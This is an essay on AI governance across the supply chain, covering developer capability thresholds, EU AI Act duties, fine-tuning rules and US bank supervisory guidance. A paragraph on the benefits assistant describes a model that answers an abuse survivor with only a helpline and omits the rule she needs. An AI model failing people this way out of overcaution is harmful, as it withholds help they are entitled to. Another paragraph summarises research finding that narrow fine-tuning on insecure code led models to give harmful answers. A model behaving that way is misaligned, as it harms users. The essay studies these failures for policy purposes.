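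A final objection is that small deployers can't test tools they didn't build. Medical practices raised it when the United States dropped its disclosure rule for predictive tools, and a town's welfare office is no better equipped to run such tests. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They note that the few companies at the top of the supply chain control the core components and have immense market power, and they don't want to exempt those companies from responsibility. But they reject the idea that testing the model can replace testing the product. They seem to be right about ordinary errors, such as a wrong income limit.

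Developers already use model-level tests for severe risks. A capability threshold is an ability that, under the developer's own policy, requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat, and "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

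Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic sets these thresholds and can also loosen them, as a product team can with its release limits.

### Two sets of duties in the EU

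The EU AI Act regulates both uses and models. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, accuracy, logging (Article 12), instructions for deployers (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). It sets separate duties for general-purpose models and adds stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
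|---|---|---|
| Object regulated | A system with an intended use, such as assessing benefit claims | A model, whatever products it ends up in |
| Trigger | Use in a listed area, or in certain regulated products | Broad abilities; for the stricter duties, normally more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute |
| Evidence | Risk management, data checks, accuracy in the intended use, logs | Documents on the model and its training; for systemic risk, adversarial tests and risk assessments |
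| Who acts | The system's provider and deployer, under national authorities | The model's supplier, under the European Commission's AI Office |
| Remedy | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the system | Correction, restriction or recall of the model |
| Largest fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed areas, which include benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. Suppliers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For about 16 months, then, the Commission can fine the supplier of a new model for breaching its duties, while the high-risk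 duties for a benefits tool built on that model have not begun. Anyone who thinks regulation should rely mainly on rules about uses would have preferred those rules to take effect first.

The compute threshold is the kind of technical rule that Wang and colleagues distrust. The Act makes it less rigid by letting the Commission add models below the threshold and letting a supplier argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

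Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that suppliers can follow to show that they meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all suppliers of general-purpose models, and a third, on safety and security, is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Under the third chapter, suppliers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also define in advance the level of each risk they would accept. A signatory's capability thresholds therefore become part of how it complies with the law, which gives the Commission some grounds to object if the company loosens them.

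### Following a benefits assistant through the chain

If a software company licenses a general-purpose model to build the benefits assistant that it sells to a city's welfare office, the model's supplier must give the company documents that explain the model's abilities and limits. The Act requires the documents to include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. A supplier that has signed the code also promises to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

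The list doesn't include error rates for any particular job, and it hardly could, because the supplier doesn't know the job. The software company has to measure those error rates itself.

At first the assistant only explains the rules, so it is probably not a high-risk system, and the software company's main duty under the Act is to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A few months later, a caseworker starts pasting in applications and asking whether each person qualifies.

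The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public assistance. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Once the high-risk duties apply, the welfare office would need risk management, test results and technical documentation for software it had only bought. The software company would have to provide information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A list of excluded uses therefore protects the software company legally as well as helping its customers. The office would do better to prevent the change, for instance with an input check that rejects application forms.

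Article 25 also turns an organisation into the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

A legal-research tool can become high-risk under the EU AI Act without any change to the software. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not those that help lawyers do so. A court that buys a product intended for law firms and uses it for this work could therefore become its provider under the Act.

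Fine-tuning may also make the software company the provider of a new *model*. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that it does if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a given model, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If the supplier trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the software company would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach a third. Going through 50,000 past cases of 1,000 tokens each three times would take 150 million tokens, or 0.001% of the original amount. Almost nobody who adapts a large model will reach this threshold, so the duties for the model stay with a supplier that may not know about the fine-tuning.

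Small amounts of fine-tuning can still have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The supplier tested its model before the software company changed it, and the software company tests only answers about benefits, so neither is likely to notice such a side effect.

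Other failures occur even when each company's part works as intended. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner asks whether she can claim benefits in her own name. The model, which its supplier trained to respond carefully to abuse, gives her a helpline number but leaves out the rule she needs. The supplier's safety tests would count that as a good answer. The software company's tests would miss the problem because benefits staff wrote the questions and none of them mentions violence.

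Errors can also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If 40 welfare offices use products built on the same model, and it misreads a common phrase about shared custody, each office might wrongly turn away three families a month. Three cases are too few to stand out from an office's ordinary mistakes. Nobody counts the total of 120 a month, because the supplier never learns the outcomes and the offices may not know that they share a model.

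Contracts can close some of these gaps. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The provider could use this agreement to ask for the supplier's safety-test questions, add its own and run both sets on the finished product. The custody error needs a different control, such as a shared incident register that records which model each product uses.

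### The gap in American bank guidance

SR 26-2, the April 2026 model risk guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, excludes generative AI and AI agents ("agentic AI"), which it describes in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls for both from their general risk-management practices.

A bank might score loan applications with a statistical model and then replace it with a language model that reads the whole application. The use and the possible harm to applicants stay the same, but the guidance on validation, outcomes analysis and effective challenge no longer applies to the tool. The agencies based the guidance's scope on the type of technology, which is the practice Wang and colleagues warn against. The bank's internal reviewers will probably lose the ability to cite the guidance when they ask for more tests. Few banks will switch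 models to escape the guidance, because nobody enforces it.

An opinion article in American Banker agreed that the old framework was a poor fit for language models, but criticized the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It also predicted that examiners would keep asking how banks test and challenge these systems.

In April, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, announced in a bulletin that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by the end of November. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether its AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. By July she was arguing for lighter regulation of low-risk uses, as Campbell reported in *Bowman*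 (2026).

In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners wanted banks to map their AI use in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and had asked whether banks had "kill switches". In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) described questions from all three agencies about how banks limit, audit and shut down AI agents.

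The first written replacement, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), came on 4 November. It gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which American federal agencies now call "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to the sophistication of the technology. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

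According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework includes a sample method that sorts uses into four tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, and whether the bank can explain the output well enough to give a rejected applicant reasons. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The framework also treats invented statements about fees and rates as a compliance risk, so it would cover a bank's chatbot that made the same kind of mistake as Air Canada's.

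Part of the OCC's framework directly addresses the chain from supplier to deployer. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a third party modifies it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that the framework covers changes to a vendor's AI, notice of incidents, and who is responsible under the contract when a model's errors harm customers.

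The OCC's framework has limited force. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator with an AI-specific framework, but calls the wording largely permissive, with frequent use of "may" and "could". The framework is also only for OCC examiners, so a state-chartered bank may use the same loan assistant under a regulator that has published nothing similar.

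The other agencies have approached the subject less directly. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has asked for comments on its technology examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency mentions agentic AI in its request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

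A joint proposal on outside suppliers may matter more for single-domain tools, because many banks buy them. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced it on 11 September, and The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that it covers oversight of subcontractors. That could include the company whose model runs inside a vendor's product. The proposal would also let banks match their checks to each supplier's risk and accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. Like SR 26-2, it would not be enforceable. A small bank that wants to know which model its loan assistant uses, and when the vendor replaces it, will probably need a contract that requires the vendor to disclose this.
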